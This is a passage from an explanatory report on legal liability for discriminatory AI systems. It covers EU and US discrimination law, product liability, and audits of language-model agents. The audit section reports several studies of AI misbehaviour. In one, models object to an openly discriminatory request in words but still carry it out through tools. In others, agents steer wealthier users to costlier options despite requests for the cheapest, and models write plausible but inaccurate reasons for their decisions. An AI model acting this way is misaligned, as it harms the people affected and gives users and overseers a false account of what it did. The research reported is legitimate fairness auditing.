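The judge, Chiara Zompì, found indirect discrimination, which does not require proof of intent. Deliveroo argued that it neither knew nor wanted to know why riders missed sessions. Zompì held that ignoring the reasons was discriminatory because it treated people who were on strike, ill or caring for a sick child the same as people who had stayed away for trivial reasons. Deliveroo could have made exceptions, since its staff already corrected a rider's statistics after a site crash or an accident that prevented the rider from working consecutive shifts.

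The court relied on the scheme's rules and on testimony, not on statistics comparing strikers with other riders. A union official testified that riders were reluctant to strike because they feared losing future work. The approach makes sense because anyone who strikes during a booked session necessarily misses it, and the rules penalize missed sessions.

For the same reason, some lawyers, including Carinci in *Tutela contro le discriminazioni e intelligenza artificiale nell'ordinamento italiano*, instead classify the case as direct discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate treatment. The label matters because a company can justify indirect discrimination by showing that it pursued a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means, whereas the exceptions for direct discrimination are much narrower. Deliveroo lost even under the more lenient test. It argued that tracking missed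 sessions was legitimate because riders were self-employed, but offered no evidence that the penalty was necessary.

Deliveroo also stressed that booking was optional, since riders could log in without a reservation. The court found that riders who did so could probably work only the sessions nobody had booked, and that some places might have none.

Deliveroo had stopped using the ranking on 2 November 2020, so there was nothing left to ban. Zompì ordered the company to publish the ruling on its website and an extract in a national newspaper, and to pay the unions €50,000. The riders received none of that money. But the unions could sue without naming any rider who had lost work, whereas the Connecticut Fair Housing Center had no standing to sue CoreLogic on its own behalf.

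### How the burden of proof shifts

The Italian rule on proof implements EU equality directives and works as follows:

1. The claimant proves facts, which may include statistics, from which a court can presume discrimination.
2. The defendant must then prove that it did not discriminate. If a neutral rule disadvantaged a protected group, the defendant has to justify the rule.
3. If the defendant's evidence leaves the question open, the claimant wins.

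Secrecy can make the first step easier. The leading example is a 1989 ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) on the Danish company Danfoss. According to *Handels- og Kontorfunktionaerernes Forbund i Danmark v Dansk Arbejdsgiverforening for Danfoss*, a summary by the Czech government office (Úřad vlády ČR), the company added individual supplements to basic pay for factors such as mobility, training and length of service. A union acting for two women showed that men in their pay grades earned more on average. The women could not tell why they earned less than a man doing the same work.

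The CJEU held that when a pay system is "totally lacking in transparency", a woman only has to show that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees. The employer must then prove that the system does not discriminate. If she had to prove more, she would have no effective way to enforce her right to equal pay.

The Court held that if "mobility" meant adapting to different hours and workplaces, Danfoss could defend it by showing that the job required this. If it meant quality of work and systematically disadvantaged women, the company could not defend it, because the Court found it inconceivable that women's work was generally worse. This reasoning could be used against an AI agent that scores "quality" and consistently ranks women lower, because a court would have reason to distrust the score. Danfoss did not need any special justification for using length of service,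 but the Court added in *Cadman* (2006) that an employer must justify it if the worker raises serious doubts.

The women at Danfoss did not have to identify which supplement caused the disparity, whereas a Title VII plaintiff normally has to name the practice responsible. The American exception for inseparable processes would probably not have helped them, because Danfoss could presumably have separated its supplements. An American court would therefore have expected the women to get the details through discovery, which gives plaintiffs access to internal records that European claimants often cannot get.

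The two systems also differ over who has to address less discriminatory alternatives. In the United States the plaintiff has to identify one, whereas in Europe the employer has to show, as part of its defence, that its practice was necessary.

Suppose a European company used the recruiting agent that favoured short commutes, and its own test had shown that dropping commuting distance closed most of the racial gap with little downside. In the United States, the rejected candidates would have to obtain that test. In Europe, once they had shown the original gap, the company would have to prove that it needed to favour short commutes, which the test would make difficult.

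### What a claimant can find out

Claimants still need the initial facts, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can help them obtain some of them. It restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people and entitles those people to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency, the agency argued that it only calculated scores and that its customers made the decisions. The Court disagreed, National Law Review reports, holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. A credit agency therefore cannot escape the GDPR's rules on automated decisions just because a lender has the final say. In the CoreLogic case, by contrast, the landlord's later choices protected the vendor,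 though that case concerned liability for discrimination, not data rights. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information promptly called *SCHUFA* ground-breaking for AI-based decisions too, in *Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023).

The CJEU explained what people are entitled to know in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had judged her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her even suggested that her credit was very good.

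The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so handing over a formula is not enough. A company also cannot refuse because its system is too complex. It may be enough to say how far different personal data would have changed the result.

That kind of explanation can expose a proxy. A rejected candidate who learns that a closer address would have led to an interview has reason to suspect a racial disparity. A rider who learns that missing a session during a strike lowered their score has most of the evidence needed for a case against Deliveroo. But an explanation of one result, like Mikhail Arroyo's file at CoreLogic, does not show a pattern across many people.

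An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed requiring Dun & Bradstreet to provide a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after the woman's assessment. The expert wanted her to be able to check that the company was telling the truth. The proposal was also closer to what a discrimination claimant needs, because a list that also recorded sex or age could reveal a disparity.

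The CJEU held that if a company says the information includes trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the claimant may see and can allow the company to withhold its model. The Court also held that Austria's rule that trade secrets normally override the right of access was incompatible with the GDPR.

### Platform workers and the AI Act

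Italian courts have continued to examine delivery platforms. Carinci describes a Palermo ruling of 17 November 2023 as a case of potential discrimination on several grounds. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that in 2026 a Milan court placed the Italian businesses of Glovo and Deliveroo under judicial supervision over labour exploitation, not discrimination. It also reports that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August for dismissing drivers through automated systems. The regulators did not have to show that Uber treated one group of drivers worse than another.

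The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 gives platform workers rights that would have helped the riders in Bologna. Platforms must tell workers how automated systems judge their performance and consult workers' representatives before changing those systems. Workers can contest significant decisions and have a person review them, as The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026) explains. Only a human may suspend or dismiss a worker.

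Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, Haász (2026) reported in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic already met parts of the directive. Germany and Denmark had not published draft laws, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. Until these countries act, riders there generally cannot enforce the directive against a private platform, because a directive binds states, not companies.

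The EU's AI Act could provide better evidence. Under the Act, many systems used to hire people, manage workers or score credit are high-risk. Their vendors must examine training data for possible bias and design the systems to keep logs, which deployers must retain for at least six months. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties until 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The records could help a claimant shift the burden of proof in a discrimination case, or help a company meet it, although the Act does not itself shift that burden.

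### When even the deployer cannot explain the agent

Deliveroo could have explained its scores, and Danfoss knew what criteria it used to set pay. Shifting the burden of proof gave both companies a reason to disclose what they knew. But a deployer may not know why a language-model agent rejected a candidate, and the vendor may not know either.

The burden shift could still work, because the deployer does not have to reconstruct the reasons for every rejection. It can rerun the agent on the same applications with one detail changed to see what alters the results, and check whether the agent's choices predict success in the job. A company that has never tested its agent would have little evidence to offer and would probably lose. This seems fair, since the company chose to use the agent. If being unable to explain a decision were a defence, companies would have a reason to prefer systems that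 nobody understands.

Asking the agent to explain itself would not be enough, because a language model can write a plausible reason for almost any rejection and *Dun & Bradstreet* requires an account of what actually happened. An employer that bought the agent would also need the vendor's cooperation to test it properly, so the contract should require it.

The claimant's first step is harder, because opacity alone does not shift the burden of proof. The union at Danfoss had average pay figures, and the unions in Bologna could work out the harm from rules that Deliveroo had published. An agent that weighs each application as a whole has no such rules, so a claimant would need results for many people. Unions can collect these from members, and campaigners can test a public system, as they did before the Dutch and French findings against Meta. A single rejected applicant can do neither, and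 the CJEU held in *Meister* (2012) that they have no right to learn whom the employer hired instead, though an employer's refusal to disclose anything can count towards a presumption of discrimination.

The deployer may also lack the data it needs to defend itself. European employers usually know their workers' sex and age, but many do not record ethnic origin, and the GDPR restricts the collection of data about it. Shifting the burden of proof is therefore likely to be most useful in cases about sex or age, where both sides have data.

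## Product liability in the European Union and the United States

A European employer that has to justify its AI agent's choices may know little about how the vendor built the agent. Product liability lets an injured person claim directly against the maker, often without proving even carelessness, but only for certain kinds of harm.

### The new EU directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces rules from 1985. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, and member states must write it into national law by that date.

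The directive treats software as a product, whether customers install it or use it online as a service. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer, and so does a company that builds a system for its own use, such as an employer that writes its own recruiting agent. Free and open-source software falls outside the directive if nobody supplies it commercially.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold, and a maker remains liable when a product designed to develop unexpected behaviour causes harm. A vendor therefore can't defend itself just by saying that it never told its agent to behave that way. It can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law excludes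 that defence. The defence would rarely help with a disparity that a simple comparison between groups would have revealed.

Suppose a hospital tells an agent to fill its appointment book quickly. The agent gives later slots to people who speak the local language poorly, because their calls take longer. One patient's infection becomes much worse while she waits, and she sues the agent's maker. The case would run as follows:

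1. She presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible. The maker must then disclose relevant evidence, which can include new documents compiled from existing data, such as a table of waiting times by language.
2. If the maker does not comply, the court presumes that the agent is defective. It presumes the same if she shows that the agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury.
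3. If proof is still excessively difficult despite the disclosure, for example because of technical complexity, she only has to show that a defect is likely, or that it is a likely cause of her injury. She doesn't have to explain how the AI works.

The maker can rebut each presumption. The disclosure rule covers only evidence the defendant has, so it may not help if only the hospital has the waiting times. But a nurse's mistake that contributed to the injury does not reduce the maker's liability. That is more favourable to claimants than the CoreLogic ruling, in which the landlord's later choices protected the vendor. The patient still has to establish that the defect helped cause her injury.

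### Why discrimination alone does not count

The patient can claim because she was physically injured. Other patients who waited longer but recovered normally have no claim under the directive, even if the agent disadvantaged their whole group. The directive's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain a European law, state that pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination "should not by themselves trigger liability". The binding text covers only death or personal injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that the owner does not use professionally. Member states cannot add discrimination to that list, but they can allow compensation for it under other laws.

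Personal injury includes medically recognized damage to psychological health. According to the recitals, a doctor must certify the damage, and it must affect the person's general health and be serious enough that it could require treatment. Humiliation or disappointment would not qualify, but clinical depression might.

Suppose a candidate is rejected for a job paying €40,000 a year and becomes depressed. Therapy costs €2,000, and the candidate is too ill to do their existing job for three months, losing €7,500. The directive could cover the €9,500 lost to the illness, and possibly compensation for suffering if national law allows it. It would not cover the €40,000 salary, because the rejection caused that loss, not the illness.

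Even the smaller claim would be hard to win. Many people become depressed after a fair rejection, so the candidate would have to show that the defect caused the depression. The directive also defines a defect by safety, not fitness for use, so a court might not find a recruiting agent defective just because it ranks people badly.

The AI Act provides an argument against that, because it requires vendors to check training data for biases that could affect health and safety or lead to discrimination. A candidate could argue that the duty is a mandatory safety rule, so breaking it creates a presumption of defect. The vendor would reply that the rule protects people from unfair rejection, not from depression. No court can settle this soon, because the duty does not apply until December 2027.

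### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission had proposed a second law in September 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault, including negligence. It would have covered more kinds of harm, because it applied to any damage that national law already compensated. The Commission's announcement gave discrimination in AI recruitment as an example. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect member states and the Parliament to agree on it.

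Under the proposal, someone who suspected that a high-risk AI system had harmed them could have asked the vendor or deployer for evidence and, if refused, sought a court order. If the defendant in a damages claim disobeyed such an order, the court would have presumed a breach of its duty of care. Courts could also have presumed, in some circumstances, that a breach had led to the system's output.

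Suppose a vendor failed to check its training data for bias and its agent then ranked a woman low. She would still have had to prove the breach, show that it had probably influenced the ranking, and prove that the ranking caused her harm that national law compensates. But she would not have had to trace exactly how the data produced the ranking.

The second change would have added little against employers, because equality law already shifts the burden of proof without requiring fault. It would have mattered more against vendors, which equality law may not reach. The right to evidence could have helped against both, since test results for the hiring software might have shown a disparity that a rejected applicant could not otherwise prove. The new product liability directive has a similar disclosure rule, but only for claims about the kinds of damage it lists.

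### Whether American courts treat software as a product

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and courts disagree about whether software is a product. The leading case on risk scores is the Third Circuit's *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie* (2020). A New Jersey court released a man before trial, and days later he allegedly murdered June Rodgers's son. The state's release system used the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that estimates the risk that defendants will flee or endanger others. Rodgers sued the foundation responsible for the formula.

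The court used the definition in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, under which a product is tangible property distributed commercially, or something distributed and used in a sufficiently similar way. The formula did not qualify because the foundation did not distribute it commercially, which Rodgers did not contest, and because a formula is nothing like tangible property. The Third Circuit agreed with the trial judge that information and recommendations are not products, and that strict liability for distributing ideas would raise serious free-speech concerns.

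The trial judge had also found that Rodgers had not plausibly alleged causation. He wrote that the tool "merely informs a judge's decision", as quoted in *Federal Lawsuit Challenging New Jersey Bail Reform Dismissed* (2019), an announcement by Arnold Ventures, the foundation's successor. The appeals court did not need to decide the causation question.

The decision is not binding precedent, and a company that sells hiring software could not use the first reason. The second reason would help a vendor whose software only produces scores, since a score is a kind of recommendation. It would be less helpful to a vendor whose agent writes to candidates and rejects them, because the agent acts on its own rankings. No court has drawn that distinction yet, so this is an inference.

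A federal court in Florida was more receptive in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after allegedly becoming obsessed with a chatbot. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports that the company argued strict liability doesn't apply to software because it is not a tangible good, but the judge let the claim proceed. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product?* (2025) explains that the ruling treats the app as a product only if the alleged defect lies in its design and not in the ideas or expressions it contains.

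Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) connects this reasoning to lawsuits over social media addiction, in which courts examined how particular features work. The judge in *Garcia* also let a claim proceed against Google as the alleged maker of a component, which matters for companies whose general-purpose models power other companies' agents. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

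A recruiting agent's preference for short commutes looks like a design feature, because it comes from the choice of inputs and target. The vendor could answer that a ranking expresses an opinion about who will do well. Applicants could reasonably cite *Garcia* in reply, but it was an early ruling by one trial judge in a case about a child's death.

### Lost wages without an injury

Even if an American court accepts that a recruiting agent is a product, a rejected applicant usually cannot recover lost wages through a product liability claim. Courts generally do not allow these claims for pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from injury to the person or their property. If a warehouse robot breaks a worker's leg and the worker loses $20,000 in wages, the robot's maker may have to pay, because the lost wages result from a physical injury. If a recruiting agent wrongly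 rejects the same worker and the worker loses $20,000, the loss is purely economic. Courts also restrict product liability claims for emotional distress without physical injury, though the rules vary by state.

One reason for the rule is that buyers and sellers can divide financial risks in their contract, but job applicants have no contract with the vendor and often do not know its name. Another reason is that financial losses can spread to an unlimited number of people. The scale of the Workday case shows that this concern is realistic for hiring software.

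### What the AI LEAD Act would change

The *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill by Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley, would remove both barriers by treating AI systems as products under federal law and defining harm to include "financial or reputational injury". Individuals, groups of claimants and attorneys general could sue. The bill's findings cite teenagers who died after using chatbots, and its text never mentions discrimination, but its definition of harm is broad enough to cover a lost job.

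A developer would be liable for failing to take reasonable care in design or warnings, for breaking an express promise about the product, or for selling a product in an unreasonably dangerous condition. The last is strict liability, so it would apply even if the developer had taken every precaution. "Design" would include the choice of training data, testing, and the system's unexpected behaviours. This definition partly addresses an objection in *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) that product liability assumes a tool with little autonomy and does not account for one that creates risks independently.

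Deployers would generally be liable only if they substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, a court would have to dismiss a deployer that asked to be dismissed, as long as the developer was in the case and able to pay. If the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer could be liable in its place. Developers could not use contracts to waive claimants' rights or unreasonably limit their own liability. The law would also cover harm that happened before it passed. Claimants would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause.

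The bill has made little progress. PolicyRisk, a site that tracks legislation, lists no roll-call votes on it and two additional sponsors, who joined in March 2026. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. Durbin is retiring then, so Hawley or someone else would have to reintroduce it.

In October 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft bill that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). A Senate bill introduced the same month would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

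### The design-defect test and the recruiting agent

A claimant alleging a design defect under the U.S. Senate bill would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm, and that leaving it out made the product "not reasonably safe". The claimant would not have to prove this if the design was manifestly unreasonable. The bill ties this test to the claim for lack of care, so it is unclear whether the test would also apply to strict liability. Many states already use a similar test for ordinary products.

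Proving a less discriminatory alternative under Title VII takes different evidence:

| | Less discriminatory alternative | Reasonable alternative design |
|---|---|---|
| Main defendant | The employer | The developer |
| What the alternative must reduce | The gap between groups | The foreseeable risk of harm |
| What else it must do | Serve the employer's need | Be reasonable, considering its cost and usefulness |
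| When it matters | When the employer refuses to adopt it | When the developer sells or distributes the product |
| Protected group | Required | Not required |

In the recruiting example, dropping commuting distance closed most of the racial gap and only slightly lowered the share of hires who stayed a year. This is good evidence of a less discriminatory alternative. The vendor could have made the change before sale, since it only had to remove one input and retrain the agent.

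The same results are much weaker evidence of a safer design. Both versions of the agent invite 800 people and reject 1,200. The second invites 80 more Black candidates and 80 fewer white ones, so it changes who is rejected but not how many. A safer brake, by contrast, reduces injuries. If harm means wrongly rejecting someone who would have stayed, the original version may cause slightly less of it. The second version is better only if the gap between groups is itself a harm, a judgment that comes from discrimination law.

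The claimant would also have to prove that the design caused their own loss. The original agent rejected 700 Black candidates. If the new version still invites everyone the old one invited, it would have invited 80 of those 700, or about 11%. A typical rejected Black candidate therefore could not show that they probably lost an interview because of the design. To show that, they would need the vendor to run their application through both versions. Even one of the 80 would have lost an interview and not necessarily a job. If the company hires one in ten interviewees, about eight of the 80 would have been hired, and it may be impossible to identify them.

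The bill would let a court infer a defect from the kind of incident that defects ordinarily cause. This would not help rejected job applicants much, because most applications fail even when the software works properly.

A product claim is more promising when the agent makes a mistake. Suppose it treats certain foreign degrees as no degree and rejects qualified immigrants as a result. Correcting the fault reduces the number of wrong decisions, so the corrected design is better even without comparing groups. A candidate whose degree the agent misread could also identify the error in their own file. Product liability is least useful when the agent's predictions are accurate but reflect opportunities that were already unequal.

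The European Union's directive defines a defect by the safety that the public can expect, so it does not require proof of an alternative design. An alternative could still be useful evidence, but under the directive a product is not defective merely because a better one exists.

### The case for and against using product liability

The best argument for product liability is that it applies to the company that can fix the problem. Mobley has spent years trying to prove that Workday is legally an agent of the employers he applied to, which he would not need to prove in a product claim. A developer that corrects its model can protect applicants at hundreds of employers at once. As in a disparate-impact case, the plaintiff in a product claim does not have to prove intent, but can receive compensation that Title VII does not allow in disparate-impact cases.

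Still, the objection about lost opportunities rests on more than old legal categories. When several people apply for one job, most will be rejected however good the software is, so the loss alone does not show that anything went wrong. Discrimination law identifies which losses are wrongful by specifying protected traits and allowing employers to justify their criteria. If financial injury were enough for a product liability claim, any rejected applicant could sue over any flaw in the software, whether or not it was discriminatory. Courts might respond by interpreting "not reasonably safe" so narrowly that discrimination claims failed as well.

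Congress could reach developers more directly with a discrimination statute aimed at them. The AI Civil Rights Act would protect people from discrimination by algorithms and let them sue for violations, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). The bill had not advanced beyond introduction by August 2026. Such a statute suits claims over a lost job or flat better than product liability, which is a better fit for the hospital patient whose infection worsened.

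The AI LEAD Act would also direct product claims mainly at the developer, even when the employer made the more important choice. In the recruiting example, the employer told the agent to hire cheaply and keep people for a year. If the employer used the agent as the vendor intended, it could usually get dismissed from a product claim. Applicants would have to sue the employer separately under Title VII, which the bill would leave in place.

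## Tests of language-model agents and the problem of proof

A rejected applicant who brings a product claim may need the vendor to run the application through two versions of its agent. Discrimination claims call for similar tests. Researchers have begun to run such tests on language models that make decisions, but nearly always with fictional people in simulated settings, so the results show what can go wrong without measuring how often real applicants are disadvantaged.

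### A name-swap test with 7,909 decisions

*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a name alone changes a model's decision. The researchers wrote fictional profiles without demographic details and gave each profile six names, chosen to suggest a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. In hiring, the model decided whether to advance the candidate and gave a score from 0 to 100. In lending, it approved or refused a loan and chose an interest tier. In medical triage, it decided whether to escalate a case and rated its urgency. Each version was sent in a separate call, so the model could not compare it with the others.

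The researchers collected 7,909 decisions in June and August 2026 from four models: Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Fable, and Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model that anyone can download and run. Sometimes the model had to decide at once, and sometimes it first had to reason step by step or imagine a debate between an advocate and a sceptic. In another condition it could ask for one more piece of information.

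Each of these "agent" conditions was a single model call. The model wrote the whole debate in one response, and nobody answered the requests for information. Disparities did not generally grow as the conditions became more agent-like, but this is weak evidence about an agent that searches for candidates and writes to them over several days.

### Why six groups differ more than two runs

A language model often gives the same profile different scores on different runs, so researchers have to separate the effect of a name from that variation. In an earlier draft, Morla and colleagues divided the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores by the typical difference between two identical runs. The ratio was about 2.4, which they interpreted as a substantial disparity.

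It was almost entirely an artefact, because the extremes of six random numbers lie further apart than two random numbers do. If scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected distance is 1.128σ for two draws and 2.534σ for six, and

2.534 / 1.128 ≈ 2.25.

Suppose a model's scores have a standard deviation of 4 points from run to run. Two runs on the same profile will differ by 4.5 points on average, and the highest and lowest of six will differ by 10.1, even if names have no effect. The spread across six names should therefore be compared with the spread across six runs on the same profile, not with the difference between two. This correction reduced the number of results above the noise level from 32 of 40 to 10.

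When samples are small, the gap between the highest and lowest of several groups can be large by chance. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) assigned 20 fictional personas from each group to GPT-5.4, had each persona choose between two actions, and measured this gap. Even if all six racial groups had the same 50% chance of choosing an action, the gap would average about 28 percentage points (2.534 × √(0.25 / 20) ≈ 0.28). The atlas accounts for this by testing each result against simulations in which every group has the same rate. Its groups are traits of the agent's own persona, not of people the agent judges, so the results bear only indirectly on discrimination law. But an expert witness who compares the highest and lowest of several racial groups needs the same precaution, as does anyone applying the four-fifths rule to many small groups.

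### Small effects in hiring

Morla and colleagues also tested for a consistent order among the groups. They shuffled the six labels within each profile 10,000 times and checked how often the shuffled groups had average scores as far apart as the real ones. After they corrected for the number of tests, four of 34 combinations of model, domain and condition showed a statistically significant difference. All four were in hiring, and in each the white-male names had the lowest average score. The gap between the highest and lowest groups was 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100.

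These effects are small, and their direction is uncertain. In one result that narrowly failed the statistical test, Haiku scored Black-male names lowest, with a larger gap of 4.5 points. The hiring test had a 98% chance of detecting a large effect but only a 66% chance of detecting a moderate one, so the other results do not show that the models are fair. The names also suggest more than race, since two models that rated the Hispanic names without profiles judged that most belonged to immigrants.

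A small shift in scores can still matter near a cutoff. When Sonnet decided directly, it advanced 50.0% of the white-male versions and 64.6% of the Black-female ones. The ratio of 0.77 was the only one of the 34 results below the four-fifths threshold. With 24 profiles and two calls for each, the gap was seven decisions. If each group had consisted of 48 unrelated applicants, z would be about 1.4 and a court would probably attribute the gap to chance. The evidence is somewhat stronger than that because the profiles were matched, with only the applicants' names differing.

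### When an instruction not to discriminate fails

An employer might respond by telling the model to ignore race and sex. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that four such instructions worked in a test with little more than a CV. But when the researchers added details a real employer might supply, such as its name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page, gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates appeared despite the instructions. The gaps always favoured Black over white and female over male candidates.

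The gaps were hard to predict. Three commercial models had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they were given Meta's company description and answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models reasoned before answering, and returned when the employer asked for only the top 10% of candidates. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's description made little difference.

Removing names did not solve the problem either. When Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous CVs, models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. Mobley attended Morehouse, but his case concerns different software.

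The researchers did reduce the gaps, to below 2.5 points, by changing the model's internal activity. They found the patterns that correspond to race and sex, and moved every candidate to the midpoint between the groups. This method requires access to the model's internals, which an employer that rents a commercial model does not have. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current ones. The warning about testing in bare settings is more likely to remain valid, because a vendor cannot test every combination of company description and hiring rule that its customers will use.

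### Bias in a group of models

Some companies have several models discuss a decision before settling on an answer. *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) tested groups of three different models that debated whether a bank customer was a high credit risk or whether a person earned over $50,000. It compared the groups' results for men and women with those of each model working alone.

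In one group of three models deciding about income, accuracy for men and women differed by 0.109, 0.108 and 0.115 when the models worked alone. When they debated, the gap was 0.133 or 0.136, depending on the format. Another group had a smaller gap than any of its members had alone. Across all the simulations, debate usually reduced bias a little, but in the worst cases one measure of it rose about tenfold. Testing each model separately would not have revealed which groups would do badly.

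That is a good reason to test the whole system, but a few different decisions could shift the individual figures. The income test used 488 people, and if half were women, changing about six decisions about one sex could move the gap from 0.109 to 0.133. The prompts also stated each person's sex, which a careful lender would not do, and a gap in accuracy is not the same as a gap in approvals.

### Agents with tools and private information

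A model that can use tools may object to a request in words and still carry it out. In *Lumen-bench*, Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026) gave 30 models ordinary workplace tools and sent them openly unethical requests in five languages. One request was to show only male candidates because women take maternity leave. Llama-3.3-70B set up the filter in four of the languages and refused in Spanish. In 8.6% of the cases where models made a substantive tool call, they refused or objected in words but still carried out the harmful action. That figure is approximate because it relies on another model's judgements, which a human reviewer often disputed in this category. The requests were also deliberately discriminatory, rather than neutral instructions such as to fill a post quickly.

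*Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested for something closer to discrimination without intent. The researchers gave shopping agents a neutral request, such as finding a flight for a meeting in Chicago, along with a fictional user's profile or emails. Eight of the 13 models systematically recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. With Claude Opus 4.8, the gap was $198 for flights and $284 a month for health insurance. Even when users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poorer ones.

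The agents steered richer users towards higher prices, though wealth is not a protected trait. This might reflect a preference for better seats, except where the user had asked for the cheapest. It matters for discrimination law because nobody told the agents to consider wealth, and they could infer it from unrelated emails. Since wealth differs between racial groups, the same behaviour could produce a racial disparity, though the study did not test for one.

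### Random variation

An agent may invite a candidate on one run and reject the same candidate on the next. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which minimizes randomness, does not fully solve this. Morla and colleagues sent three identical requests to a model at temperature zero and got two different actions. A single replay therefore cannot show why the agent rejected a candidate.

Many replays can show more. Suppose experts run a rejected Black applicant's file 100 times under her own name and 100 times under a typically white name. The agent invites her 40 times under the first and 60 times under the second. The difference of 0.20 has a standard error of

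√(0.4 × 0.6 / 100 + 0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.07,

so chance is an unlikely explanation. The name affects her prospects.

It is harder to say whether the agent rejected her on the day because of her name. It rejected her in 60 runs under her own name and in 40 under the other, so the name accounts for at least 20 of the 60 rejections, or one third. It may account for more, but nobody can observe the same run under both names. A court could not clearly determine from these runs whether she would probably have been invited under the other name. This matters less when a group sues over a disparity, though it can complicate deciding who should receive compensation.

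Smaller effects take more runs to detect. Experts would need about 1,600 runs under each name to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between invitation rates of 50% and 55%. They also have to vary the order in which the agent sees its options. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found that shopping agents strongly favour the first option, and *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that the effects of position are large and differ between models. If experts always listed the white candidate first, they could mistake an effect of position for an effect of race. The agent's logs should therefore record what it saw and in what order.

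### Model versions that have changed

Companies often replace a model long before a lawsuit reaches trial, and *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* found that upgrades from the same provider can change what an agent chooses. Even researchers can lose track of versions. When Morla and colleagues tested commercial models in August 2026, they recorded only the product tier, such as Sonnet, because the software they used did not report the exact version.

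A useful log would record the exact model version, instructions, settings and tools in use at the time. A deployer can keep a copy of a downloadable model, with a digital fingerprint to prove that nobody has altered the copy. Only the vendor can keep an old version of a hosted model running, so a contract that secures the vendor's help with testing should also require the vendor to do this. A rejected person can obtain the version number under Colorado's new act, but it is of little use for rerunning the decision if the vendor has retired the model.

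If the old model is no longer available, experts can test only its replacement, which is a different system. If the deployer kept the old model's decisions, experts can still use them as evidence by counting how many people from each group it rejected. But they cannot find the cause of a disparity or test whether a small change to the model would have reduced it.

### Memory and personal context

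An agent that remembers earlier work can start to behave differently even if its model stays the same. Suppose a recruiting agent notes in March that two candidates from one neighbourhood missed their interviews, and in April it treats an applicant from that neighbourhood more sceptically as a result. Rerunning the April application with an empty memory might produce an interview invitation and hide the problem.

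The shopping experiments suggest that restricting an agent's access to a user's emails can, unexpectedly, widen disparities. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could open only two emails, its flight gap was $175, compared with $91 when it could read the whole inbox. It nearly always opened the two financial emails first, so other details did not dilute their influence. Priyanshu and colleagues did not test memory that lasts from one conversation to the next. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) found a related risk, that giving an agent a demographic persona unrelated to its task could make it perform worse.

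The deployer should save the agent's memory as it stood at each decision, together with every document the agent opened. Experts could then rerun the application with the original memory, with an empty one, and with only the suspicious note removed. If the gap in outcomes between groups disappears only when the note is removed, they have found part of the cause. But the saved memory does not show whether the note itself resulted from unfair treatment. For example, the agent may have offered people from the neighbourhood mentioned in the note the least convenient interview times. To find out, experts would have to examine the records of earlier decisions, which would contain other applicants' private information.

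### Missing data on protected traits

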